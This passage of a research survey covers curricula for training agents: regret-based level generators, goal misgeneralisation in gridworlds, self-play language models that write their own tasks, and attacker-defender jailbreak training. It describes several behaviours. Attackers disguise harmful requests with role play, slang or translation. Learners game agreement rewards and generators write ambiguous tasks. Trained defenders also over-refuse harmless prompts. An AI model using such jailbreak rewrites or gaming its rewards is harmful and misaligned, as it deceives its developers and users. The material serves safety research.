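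In XLand-Minigrid, agents trained with their method solved considerably more tasks than agents trained with earlier methods, but only when the method used learnability. They also extended learnability to tasks with more than two outcomes by favouring levels where returns vary widely and the average return is close to the average for all stored levels. Training with this score beat the best earlier environment-design method in Craftax, a game of gathering, crafting and fighting, but training on the highest-scoring levels without their new generator worked about as well.

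The convergence guarantee doesn't extend to learnability, since a learner that improves its return doesn't necessarily lower its learnability.

### When most combinations are impossible

In the experiments so far, most random levels were solvable, or the researchers could begin with easy ones. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, studied a harder case by varying the instructions as well as the map. For example, the task "go to a ball, then go to a red square" is impossible on a map with no red square. When they drew tasks and maps independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable.

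ATLAS applies robust replay and ACCEL to pairs of maps and tasks. ACCEL can edit the map by moving an object or adding a room, and edit the task by adding or changing a step. The learner earns a reward only when it completes the whole task, so it never earns one on an impossible pair.

Domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. With ATLAS, the solvable share of the stored pairs rose towards 100%, and robust replay and ACCEL both performed far better than domain randomisation on 150 hand-designed problems. In one of these, the learner had to reach a square without unlocking a particular door, because unlocking it made the task impossible. The two methods had similar final scores, but ACCEL learned faster early on and was more reliable on the hardest problems.

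Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then drew each task only from objects on its map, which raised the share of solvable problems to 83.4%. With this change, domain randomisation scored about 91.6% on the hand-designed problems and matched the other methods, which gained only 1 to 3 percentage points. Domain randomisation had therefore failed earlier mostly because too few problems were solvable.

This helps explain how regret estimates can be inaccurate but still useful. They are poor at finding the levels that would help a learner most, but quite good at rejecting levels on which no agent has ever earned a reward. Rejecting those levels matters enormously when 97% of levels are impossible, but very little when 17% are. A developer could get much of the same benefit by changing the level builder to avoid impossible combinations, if there is an easy way to do so.

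### Levels written as code

The methods above adjust a fixed set of features, such as walls or control points. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instead uses a language model to write Craftax levels as Python programs. The programs can change the map, the learner's starting equipment and some of the rules, including the combat rules. The system, DiCode, repeats four steps.

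1. It picks an existing level that the learner solves at least half the time and that has no successful offspring yet, favouring levels with high learnability.
2. The language model reads a description of this level, along with the learner's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. The model turns the description into code, and the system discards any program that crashes in a short trial.
4. The learner trains on a mixture of new levels, stored levels and the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the training.

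The trial run checks that the code works but not that the level is solvable, so an impossible level can enter training once. Its learnability is then 0, so the system is unlikely to replay it.

The learner also needed a large bonus for reaching the level's goal. Without one, it ignored the goal and collected the many small rewards that Craftax gives for things like eating and gathering materials. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels the learner wasn't trying to finish.

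After 2 billion steps, DiCode's learners had an average return of 48.55 on unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated an enemy called the gnome warrior in 15%, which no other method managed. The best alternative by average return was ordinary training with no curriculum. Neither level replay nor sampling for learnability improved on it, even with the same learning algorithm.

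That comparison favours DiCode, because the other methods could vary only the terrain. When the language model could set a level's goal but not change the world, the average return fell to 42.82, so most of the gain came from better starting equipment and easier rules. When the model had neither the learner's results nor an earlier level to build on, the return was 41.12, slightly below ordinary training. Writing code therefore helped only when the model had information about what the learner could already do.

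### What a new maze can show about transfer

All these studies test the learner on levels it hasn't seen, but how much those levels differ from the training levels varies widely. DiCode's test worlds come from Craftax, the game that makes up a fifth of its training, so the result measures skill at that game. Rutherford and colleagues' 10,000 test levels come from the same random builder that supplies the training levels. Their test is good at finding rare failures among the kinds of levels that builder produces, but isn't meant to detect failures on other kinds.

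Mazes designed by people test transfer slightly more strongly, because random building would almost never produce them, but the movements, field of view and reward stay the same. Even the giant maze may demand less than its size suggests. The successful learners roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping the left hand on the wall, and the replay learners in the 2021 study had discovered the right-hand version. Either rule uses only nearby information and works in a maze of any size as long as all the walls are connected, so a learner that has picked one up needs more time in a larger maze but no new skill.

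In the five-setting version of the walking task, Parker-Holder and colleagues tested walkers on stairs, the only test obstacle that no training level contained. ACCEL's walkers succeeded on 44% to 73% of the terrain with a single familiar obstacle, but on only 12% of the terrain with stairs. Robust replay succeeded on 2% and ALP-GMM on 1%. The better curriculum still helped, but its success rate fell sharply even though the body, sensors and reward hadn't changed.

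Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods can't be expected to produce robust policies if the adjustable features don't match the situations where the learner will be used. For a language model, the closest equivalent of a new maze is probably a new wording of a familiar kind of request. A new tool or a much longer conversation would be more like adding stairs to the maze.

These tests also can't expose a proxy goal. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, the goal is a green square in both training and testing, so a learner that heads for anything green would score just as well.

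## Gridworld experiments: does the agent learn the intended goal?

Only levels where the goal isn't green can reveal that an agent has learned to head for anything green. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small worlds with levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy in this way, and varied how often those levels appeared in training. Generators that chose levels by regret usually taught the intended goal at frequencies where domain randomisation taught the proxy. They failed when they couldn't produce the distinguishing levels and, in one world, because their estimates of the reward the learner could get on those levels were too low.

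### A coin at the end of the level

The three worlds are based on an earlier study that used no adversarial generator. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

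Slightly varying an object's position during training does not always teach the agent to seek the object itself. In a maze where the cheese was always in one corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the experimenters let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the value function, which predicts future reward, had learned a proxy. In CoinRun it predicted a high reward near the end wall whether or not a coin was there. This is a problem for the two common regret estimates, which depend on such predictions. Suppose the value function predicts a reward at an empty corner. A mouse that runs there earns less than predicted, so positive value loss is close to 0, and the level that could correct the mouse looks like one it has already mastered. Abdel Sadek and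 colleagues avoided this by estimating regret from the learner's actual returns.

### Three worlds, each with a proxy

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a random square |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart |
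| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the second world, the episode ends as soon as the mouse touches either object, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish loses the cheese. In the third, opening a chest uses up a key. Picking up every key makes sense when there are three keys and ten chests. With ten keys and three chests, at least seven keys are useless, and a detour to fetch them delays the reward. The classification is approximate in this world, since all the keys may lie on the way to the chests.

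Each world is a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The learner sees the whole grid, so irreducible regret can't interfere as it does in a T-maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed ordinary and distinguishing levels, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying distribution, and ran baselines at 0% and 100%. They trained learners with domain randomisation, robust level replay and ACCEL, which edits stored levels. All three methods gave the learner the same amount of training, although the regret-based ones needed extra attempts at levels to score them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls or the mouse but never the cheese, so they couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

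The generators scored levels in one of two ways:

estimated regret = highest return so far on the level − current average return

exact regret = best possible return − current average return

To compute exact regret, the program had to solve every level. In the cheese worlds it found the shortest path to the cheese. A path of d steps earns a return of 0.999^(d−1), so a 25-step path earns about 0.98 and a 100-step path about 0.91. Because a slower route reduces the return only slightly, while missing the cheese loses nearly all of it, distinguishing levels have high regret once a mouse has learned to head for the corner. In keys and chests, the program compared 21,600 possible collection orders for each level.

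### How rare is too rare?

After training, each learner faced 256 new levels from the distinguishing builder.

| World | Share at which domain randomisation teaches the true goal | Regret-based generators |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All succeed at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeed at shares where domain randomisation fails |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | Succeed at lower shares with exact regret; ACCEL with estimated regret does worse than domain randomisation |

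ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. Level replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods, though not in keys and chests.

Based on the listed settings, a domain-randomised run in a cheese world trains on roughly 1.6 million levels. At a share of 1%, about 16,000 of these would have had the cheese on a random square, yet the mouse still learned to run to the corner. The proportion of such distinguishing levels was too low, and their number didn't make up for that. ACCEL draws about as many new levels in a run, so at a share of 0.001% it would have had only about 16 distinguishing levels to work from.

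A low score alone could mean that the mouse was lost. To rule this out, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked ordinary levels, where learners scored well under nearly every mixture. The exception was keys and chests at 100%, where training contained no ordinary levels. They also calculated the proxy reward that learners would have earned on the distinguishing levels. Proxy reward was high where true reward was low, so these learners were capable but had the wrong goal.

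Longer training helped only a little. In the dish world, domain randomisation at a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The dish world's threshold also depends on how many times the learner's input marks the dish's position. The experimenters marked it six times, and the cheese's position once, to make the proxy easy to learn. When they marked the dish only once, every method was fairly robust, even at small shares. Extra copies made domain randomisation much more likely to teach the proxy but made little difference to the regret-based methods. A developer therefore couldn't use 1% or 10% as a safe minimum outside these worlds.

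Generators that minimised return did far worse. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, about 80% of the levels they stored were unsolvable for most mixtures, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels from the random builder. Learners trained with these generators performed poorly even on ordinary levels. Theory predicts this failure for the minimax objective, and here it prevented the learner from acquiring either skill or the right goal.

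### Raising the share of rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded how often each generator chose distinguishing levels during training. Under domain randomisation, this rate equals the underlying share. The regret-based generators chose distinguishing levels more often than that in every world, except when they used estimated regret in keys and chests. The rate fell with the underlying share, and every method except ACCEL with exact regret had a point below which its learner went back to the proxy.

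This pattern suggests that the generator works by giving the learner more practice on rare levels, but it is a correlation. For a better test, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how easily ACCEL can copy those levels and left the rest of the method alone. They used four kinds of editing, each making 12 small changes to a level. Two of them include a *biased reset*, which puts the cheese on a random square at the rate set by the underlying share and otherwise returns it to the corner. The percentages below are calculated from these rules for cheese in the corner at a share of 1%, ignoring the small chance that a random square is the corner itself or is cut off by walls.

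| What the edits do to the cheese | Chance that an edited distinguishing level is still distinguishing | Chance that an edited ordinary level becomes distinguishing |
|---|---|---|
| Never move it | 100% | 0% |
| Each edit has a 1-in-12 chance of being a biased reset | 36% | 0.6% |
| The last edit is always a biased reset | 1% | 1% |
| The last edit always moves it to a random square | About 100% | About 100% |

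Among the first three kinds of edit, performance followed the middle column. Edits that never moved the cheese worked best, and those that always ended in a biased reset worked worst, even though biased resets can turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. At these shares, multiplying a rare level seems to matter more than occasionally creating one. Because only the edits changed, this is good evidence that amplification causes the improvement.

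### Levels the generator can't reach

When the share of distinguishing levels is exactly zero, level replay has none to amplify. It can only replay levels from the random builder, which never moves the cheese out of the corner. ACCEL's standard edits don't move the cheese either, so both methods fail. A biased reset doesn't help, because at this share it always puts the cheese back in the corner. Only the fourth kind of editing, which moves the cheese freely, filled the store with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralisation, and it did so with either measure of regret.

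This is a coverage gap, a kind of situation that occurs in use but that the generator seldom or never produces. The regret calculation would have given a high score to a maze with the cheese in the middle, but the generator never produced one. The developer had to include the cheese's position among the features that vary. Choosing the right features to vary is easier than knowing in advance that "go to the corner" is the proxy, but the developer can still miss one.

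Partial gaps in the training levels have less predictable effects. In another experiment, distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the top-left corner, while the tests placed it anywhere. Domain randomisation did badly for every size of region. The regret-based generators raised the share of these restricted levels, and in some cases the agents they trained found cheese in parts of the maze where it had never appeared in training. A narrow set of levels can therefore teach a broader goal, though evidently not reliably.

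Average scores can also hide failures at particular cheese positions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of one maze and the mouse's starting square fixed, and tried the cheese in 122 different places. The better methods succeeded in more of them, but some learners failed to collect the cheese in certain places. This test used one training run per method and mixture, so the exact locations of the failures mean little, but the failures do show that these learners were well short of a minimax regret policy.

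### When the best return is underestimated

Keys and chests is the only world where a regret-based generator did worse than no adaptive generator. Its distinguishing levels contain few chests, so a learner that collects keys rarely earns a high return by chance. Regret is estimated by taking the highest return so far as the best possible, so a level where the learner has never done well appears to have little room for improvement. The returns below are invented to show the effect.

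| Level | Best possible | Highest so far | Current average | Exact regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Exact regret ranks the second level far above the first, but the estimate ranks it below. A generator using the estimate would fill its store with levels where keys are scarce, giving the learner even more practice at collecting every key.

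ACCEL suffered more from this error than level replay did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that its greater flexibility let it go further in the wrong direction. Another possible reason is that each edited level counts as new, with no record of past returns, so the learner has had few chances to show what return is achievable there.

This complicates the same paper's optimistic argument that more capable AI systems should also make more capable generators. The method should then get better at finding rare, revealing levels just as goal misgeneralisation becomes more dangerous. That seems right if the generator has a sound measure of regret. If the measure is biased, a generator that searches more widely may just find more levels that the measure overrates, and in keys and chests the more flexible generator did worse.

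The experimenters could calculate exact regret only because they could write a program to solve each level. For tasks without such a solver, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest estimating the best return with a separate agent, like the antagonist in PAIRED, or with a value network. However, a value network might also learn the proxy, as it did in CoinRun. In 2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reported that existing estimates miss challenging levels and that the problem gets worse in larger environments. It is not yet known whether its new estimate would prevent ACCEL's failure in keys and chests.

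### From three gridworlds to other goals

The experiments show that choosing levels by regret can change which goal a learner acquires, but they provide much weaker evidence about how often this would work outside a grid. The learner had four possible moves and a full view of a small maze, and the experimenters knew the true reward on every level, including the rare ones. The study therefore can't show how well the method would work with a fallible judge, or in a space of situations too large to search.

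Each world also had one planned proxy. The minimax regret theorem covers every proxy at once, but the experiments don't test this. If the true goal were a red cross, "go to red things" and "go to crosses" would both be proxies, and a level containing a red ring would expose only the first.

It is hard to predict which proxy a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, tested each on 276 pairs of objects, and found that shape generally guided their choices more than colour did. The two studies used different networks and images, which may be enough to explain the opposite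 results.

The choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young calculated a single score per object for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. An agent can thus have something like a stable ranking of objects it was never trained to compare.

Most of these agents trained in two stages, with a different target in each, and after the second stage they were still partly drawn to features of the first target. If the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new features of the second target. This could matter for an adversarial curriculum, because a generator that finds distinguishing levels late in training may have to overcome a goal the learner already has. However, Brown and Young didn't train any agents with a regret-based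 generator. The effect of order may also be modest, since a version of their predictive model that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well as the full model.

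## Experiments with language models that write their own tasks

A language model that writes its own training tasks has far more freedom than a maze builder, which combines fixed parts into mazes that a short program can check for a solution. The model can write a program that crashes or a maths problem with no answer. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that such tasks can badly damage a learner. In the experiment that tested this most directly, filtering the tasks mattered more than how the researchers rewarded the task writer or the learner.

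### One model in two roles

Papers on this kind of self-play call the generator a proposer and the learner a solver, and a single model often plays both roles. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for both roles in a Python task, with a separate prompt for each.

1. The generator writes a short function and an input, and states what it expects the output to be.
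2. A Python interpreter runs the function and records the true output.
3. A data gate, which is a filter that decides which generated tasks may enter training, admits the task or discards it.
4. The learner predicts the output 16 times without running the code.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its work in both roles.

The gate lets a task into training only if the function runs and gives the same output twice. When it is off, any task that the training program can parse gets in.

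The generator's reward is 1 minus the learner's accuracy on the task, estimated from eight attempts. This equals the learner's regret if the function has a single correct output, but if the output changes on every run, the generator is again optimizing the minimax objective.

Pu and colleagues also varied how they judged correctness when assigning rewards. In some runs, the learner earned 1 for the true output and 0 for anything else. In others, it earned the share of its 16 answers that agreed, so if 12 answers matched, each of those 12 earned 0.75, even if it was wrong. The generator's reward likewise compared the learner's answers with either the true output or the output the generator had stated.

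They then repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language built for the purpose, with 15 operators, two integer variables and one integer output. The model had no earlier training on this language, and its programs are deterministic.

| Gate | Generator's reward uses | Learner's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
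| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own stated output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own stated output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own stated output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |

In the Python experiments, every run with the gate learned, while every run without it ended below 0.01. The same split appeared on two other tests, in which the model had to find an input that would produce a given output or write working code.

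Results on the small language are more mixed. Its test had 150 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04, and the gated runs' gains of 0.07 to 0.10 are fairly uncertain. The drops to 0.38 and 0.18 are much larger, and both happened where the gate was off and the learner's reward depended on agreement.

### Two routes to collapse

The easiest way to earn a reward for agreement is to give the same answer every time. Pu and colleagues tracked the gap between this reward and the learner's true accuracy. In the ungated Python runs, the gap reached nearly 1 within about 200 steps, so the learner's answers almost always agreed but were almost never right. By then all 16 answers to a task earned the same reward, which gave training no basis for favoring one answer over another.

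Once the learner had settled on shared wrong answers, corrupted tasks earned it more reward than clean ones, so low reward did not limit the harm they did. The gate probably helps because the most common answer is more often right when a task has one clear output, so rewarding agreement then also favours accuracy.

A learner whose reward is based on true outputs can't benefit from this trick, but it collapsed on Python too. Without the gate, the generator wrote functions whose output depended on Python's internal randomisation, on how a decimal number is displayed, or on side effects. The interpreter recorded one output, but another run might have produced a different one. This generator came to make success random through ordinary training, whereas the dominant challenger described earlier would do so on purpose. In the small language, where ambiguous outputs are impossible, learners with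 this reward stayed near their starting accuracy.

Ambiguous tasks explain why the Python learner stopped improving, but they explain less well why it lost its initial accuracy. One possible cause is that the generator and learner shared weights, so updates to the generator also changed the learner. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools and found that sharing weights cut average accuracy from 47.8% to 30.4%. Their shared-weight model still outperformed the untrained one, so sharing weights doesn't cause a collapse by itself.

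### When access to true answers speeds the collapse

Two ungated Python runs rewarded the learner for agreeing with itself, and the one whose generator used true outputs collapsed in fewer steps. This is surprising because access to true outputs seems like a safeguard, and Pu and colleagues call it the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They argue that such a generator concentrates on clean, well-structured programs, on which a learner can most quickly come to agree with itself.

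That explanation is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. The reward formulas suggest another explanation. When all the learner's answers are the same wrong output, its true accuracy is 0, and a generator that uses true outputs earns the maximum reward of 1. The generator therefore writes more such tasks, which give the learner more practice at agreeing on false answers. A generator that relies on its own stated output earns less whenever it has made the same mistake as the learner, which is fairly likely when both are the same model.

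The paradox is about speed and rests on comparing two runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the learner paired with the generator with true outputs did better, ending at 0.38 against 0.18. The evidence seems firmer that true answers in the generator's reward don't protect a learner whose own reward ignores them. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards gave an accuracy of 0.67.

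### How much can leak through the gate?

Pu and colleagues next gave each task that failed the validity check a fixed chance of entering training alongside the valid tasks. They tested seven probabilities from 0% to 100%, with the pair of rewards that never uses the true output.

Training measures worsened at a lower leak rate than test accuracy did. At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the Python test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%.

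A broader score, which also included easier and less similar tasks, hid this failure. At a leak rate of 40%, it was 0.329, slightly above the model's 0.313 before training, and it fell below that only at 70%. With the strict gate it reached 0.619, so training with a 40% leak rate lost almost all of the benefit. A developer who compared the model only with its starting point would have seen a small improvement.

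These thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems, because the share of bad tasks in training depends on how many the generator writes as well as on the leak rate. If a generator writes 900 invalid tasks and 100 valid ones, a 5% leak admits 45 invalid tasks alongside the 100 valid ones, making 31% of the new material invalid. Self-play may also tolerate less error than training on a fixed set of tasks, because bad tasks affect what the generator writes next. With a fixed set, training with a checker that gives up to 15% wrong labels keeps most of the benefit of a perfect checker, according to work that Pu and colleagues cite.

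Introducing a leak partway through training also lowered accuracy. Pu and colleagues switched from the strict gate to a 5% leak after 150 steps, and by step 500 accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the strict gate was kept throughout. This result is hard to reconcile with the run that leaked 5% from the start, which ended at 0.668. Chance differences between runs may explain part of the discrepancy, so the exact effect of a small leak remains uncertain.

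With the strict gate, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the learner practised stored tasks, and levelled off after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the generator's tasks were entering training. Loosening the gate didn't help, because too few tasks were at a suitable difficulty.

### Formal verification as a strict gate

Running a function twice shows that a task has a stable answer. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check for tasks where the learner has to write a program. The generator writes a formal specification, a mathematical description of the permitted inputs and the required output. The learner writes a program with a proof, and a verifier accepts it only if the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas ordinary software tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include.

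Wilf and colleagues then trained a learner on all its solutions, accepted or not. The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt.

| Test set | With verification | Without verification |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 65.6% | 31.8% |
| MBPP | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| HumanEval | 16.2% | 7.8% |

Success fell by more than half on each set. Training without any generated tasks gave 11.0% on MBPP and HumanEval, so unverified self-play was roughly useless on MBPP and harmful on HumanEval. Success was still far above the near-zero accuracy in the ungated Python runs. One likely reason is that Wilf and colleagues restarted the learner from the original model in every round, so errors could build up in the data but not in the weights.

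Bad specifications did much less harm than bad solutions. Only 47.7% of the generator's distinct specifications were valid, but removing the check on them wasted computing time without lowering accuracy. No solution to an invalid specification could pass the verifier, so none entered training.

The verifier never accepts a program that breaks its specification, though it may reject a correct one whose proof it can't complete. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained only on accepted solutions and didn't penalise rejected ones. The verifier also can't check whether a specification describes a worthwhile task. If a specification for sorting a list requires only that the result be in order, a program that returns an empty list satisfies it.

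### Gates that depend on the learner's own answers

Many systems have no interpreter or verifier to supply an answer. R-Zero, a self-play method for maths, has the learner answer each problem several times and rewards the generator most when about half the answers match the most common one. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) ran this method for five rounds in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*. The generator's own answers were correct for 56% to 81% of its problems in the first round, depending on the set-up, and for about 32% to 39% in the last. The learner's answers can disagree because a problem is hard or because it makes no sense.

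Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, report the same incentive in generators rewarded for medium difficulty, and they give this reward only for tasks that pass a validity check. For tool use, one condition is that the learner's most common answer must match the generator's reference answer. This excludes many flawed tasks, but it also rejects any sound task on which the learner usually makes the same mistake, and finding such tasks is the main purpose of an adversarial generator. A wrong reference answer also meets this condition if the learner usually makes the same mistake as the generator.

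*Tool-R0* has a milder version of this problem. Its generator gets no difficulty reward when none of the learner's eight attempts matches the reference answer. Acikgoz and colleagues reason that such tasks are probably ill-posed or unsolvable, but a sound but hard task can also fail this test by chance, as in the bug-planting system.

Filtering also helps little when the generator writes almost no valid tasks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, ordinary self-play with filtering raised an eight-billion-parameter model's tool-use score only from 20.7% to 20.8%. The same model reached 63.6% when the generator used a growing library of instructions, examples and checks for particular kinds of task. Ordinary self-play couldn't produce any valid logic puzzles, though it raised a larger model's tool-use score from 22.2% to 59.0%.

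### Valid tasks that teach little

A generator can repeat itself even when its answers are checked perfectly. Bailey and colleagues reported that their generator drifted into "or" statements, with conclusions nearly ten times the usual length, even though Lean checked every proof. The repetition in *CompassPlay* was cruder. At one audited checkpoint, 77.5% of the generator's theorems were copies that differed from the original only in their names. Both failures resemble that of the tunnel-vision challenger, and a validity gate doesn't filter out either of them.

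Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's problems lost most of their variety between the first and second rounds. The loss showed up in measures of meaning and of how much there was to learn, but measures of repeated wording stayed flat. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch, but *R-Diverse* points out that a generator can get round this kind of penalty by returning to old types of problem in later batches.

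Dineen and colleagues tried a crude remedy that takes little compute. They blocked a random part of the generator's vocabulary and changed the blocked words with every batch, so that the generator couldn't settle into fixed templates. Five rounds of ordinary self-play had raised an eight-billion-parameter model's average maths accuracy only from 38.9% to 39.4%. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised it to 43.8%. On a model half the size, blocking a quarter lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 36.5%, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3%.

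The variety of the problems seems to matter apart from their correctness. Dineen and colleagues took the last round's problems from the larger model, kept only those whose answers a separate model confirmed, and trained a fresh learner on each set. The learner trained on the more varied problems averaged 41.3%, while the other averaged 38.2%. Wilf and colleagues saw a similar effect when they stopped refreshing the examples in their generator's prompt, which lowered performance by 10.6% on average.

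Gains often end early. Acikgoz and colleagues' smaller models typically peaked around the third round and then levelled off or declined, while a three-billion-parameter model was still improving after five. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) attributes such stagnation to generated data that no longer contains anything new the model can learn, rather than to weak optimisation of the reward.

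The learner can also cause the stall. When Bailey and colleagues used a different training algorithm, the learner's answers became nearly identical across attempts. It then solved each problem either every time or never, so the generator had no reward to learn from. With their preferred algorithm and the scoring model, a seven-billion-parameter learner eventually solved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts at each. Long self-play can therefore work, but it relied on human judgement here, because the researchers spent a long trial run reading generated problems and revising the scoring model's instructions.

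### Tasks with no answer to check

All these experiments use tasks whose answers a program or a competent mathematician could check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and concludes that training on a model's own output works where answers are checkable, as in code and maths, and degrades where they aren't. It ranks formal verifiers as the most reliable source of feedback and a model's assessment of itself as the least.

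A code interpreter can't check whether a response is harmful or honest. A developer can ask a judge for its verdict twice, but this catches only inconsistency, so a judge that always marks the same harmless medical question as dangerous would pass. Honesty is even harder to check than harm, because an honest answer can be mistaken and it is possible to mislead with literally true statements.

In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave nine judges 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. The judges' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. These comparisons were difficult by design, so the judges would probably make fewer errors on ordinary answers, but an adversarial generator would produce more of the difficult ones. Pu and colleagues could see their learner's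 reward diverge from the truth because they had the true outputs. If a judge replaced the interpreter, the same divergence could go undetected by every training measure.

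## Experiments that train an attacker and a defender together

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 train an attacker and a defender together, using rewards from judges. In their developers' tests, all three made small open models harder to attack. They gave less protection against kinds of attack absent from training, and after training with two of them, a Llama model refused more than a quarter of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in one test.

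### Three ways to set up the game

Liu and colleagues' self-play system Self-RedTeam, Paulus and colleagues' AdvGame, and Wen and colleagues' MAGIC all take seed requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts in plain and disguised versions. The attacker reasons privately, then rewrites a harmful seed to look harmless or a harmless seed to look harmful. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt.

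| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One model plays both roles | Two models | Two models |
| Updates | Both roles at once | Both models at once | One model at a time, switching every 15 steps |
| Judge in training | A classifier labels each answer | A language model compares two answers | A classifier labels each answer |
| Defender's reward | Avoiding harm and refusing only harmful prompts | Answering harmless seeds and deflecting harmful ones | Avoiding harm and refusing only harmful prompts |
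| Attacker's reward | The negative of the defender's, plus terms for format and faithfulness | Answers to harmful seeds and deflection of harmless ones | The negative of the defender's, plus a term for format |
| Unfaithful rewrites | The attacker loses reward | They lose to any faithful rewrite | No penalty in the reward |

Sharing weights between the attacker and defender saves memory, and Liu and colleagues also wanted a model to find and correct its own weak points. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is bound to be unsafe as a defender. The roles can also interfere with each other. In Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B played both roles and missed chances to practise because it refused 25.3% of the requests to rewrite a seed, compared with 0.11% or less for three Qwen2.5 models.

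Paulus and colleagues avoided this problem by using a copy of Llama that other developers had modified so that it no longer refused requests. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned their attacker on examples before the game began. The harmful ones covered 20 rewriting techniques, such as role play, slang and translation.

AdvGame's training step is the most elaborate of the three.

1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed.
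2. A judge checks whether each version keeps the seed's meaning.
3. The defender answers each faithful version twice.
4. The judge picks the better answer in each pair. For a harmless seed, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful seed, it is the better *deflection*, an answer that engages with the subject and offers safe related information.
5. The judge compares the two winning answers to decide which version came closer to fooling the defender.
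6. Training makes the winning prompts and answers more likely and the losing ones less likely.

AdvGame instructs its judge to score a flat refusal 3 to 5 out of 10 and an excellent deflection at least 8.

### Keeping a rewrite true to its seed

An attacker can cheat by changing the request. If it turns a harmless seed question into a real request for help with a crime, the defender should refuse, but a program that still uses the seed's "harmless" label would mark the refusal as a mistake.

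In Self-RedTeam, a classifier labels the rewritten prompt as harmful or harmless. The attacker gains a bonus if this label matches the seed's and loses the same amount if it doesn't. The new label also determines whether the defender should have refused, so a rewrite that changes the label doesn't teach the defender the wrong response. The check is coarse, because a request about poison could become one about fraud and keep its label. An attacker can also get more reward by giving up the bonus. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 60%.

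AdvGame's filter is stricter. A language model checks whether each rewrite keeps the seed's meaning, and an unfaithful rewrite can never beat a faithful one. If both rewrites are unfaithful, the program skips the seed.

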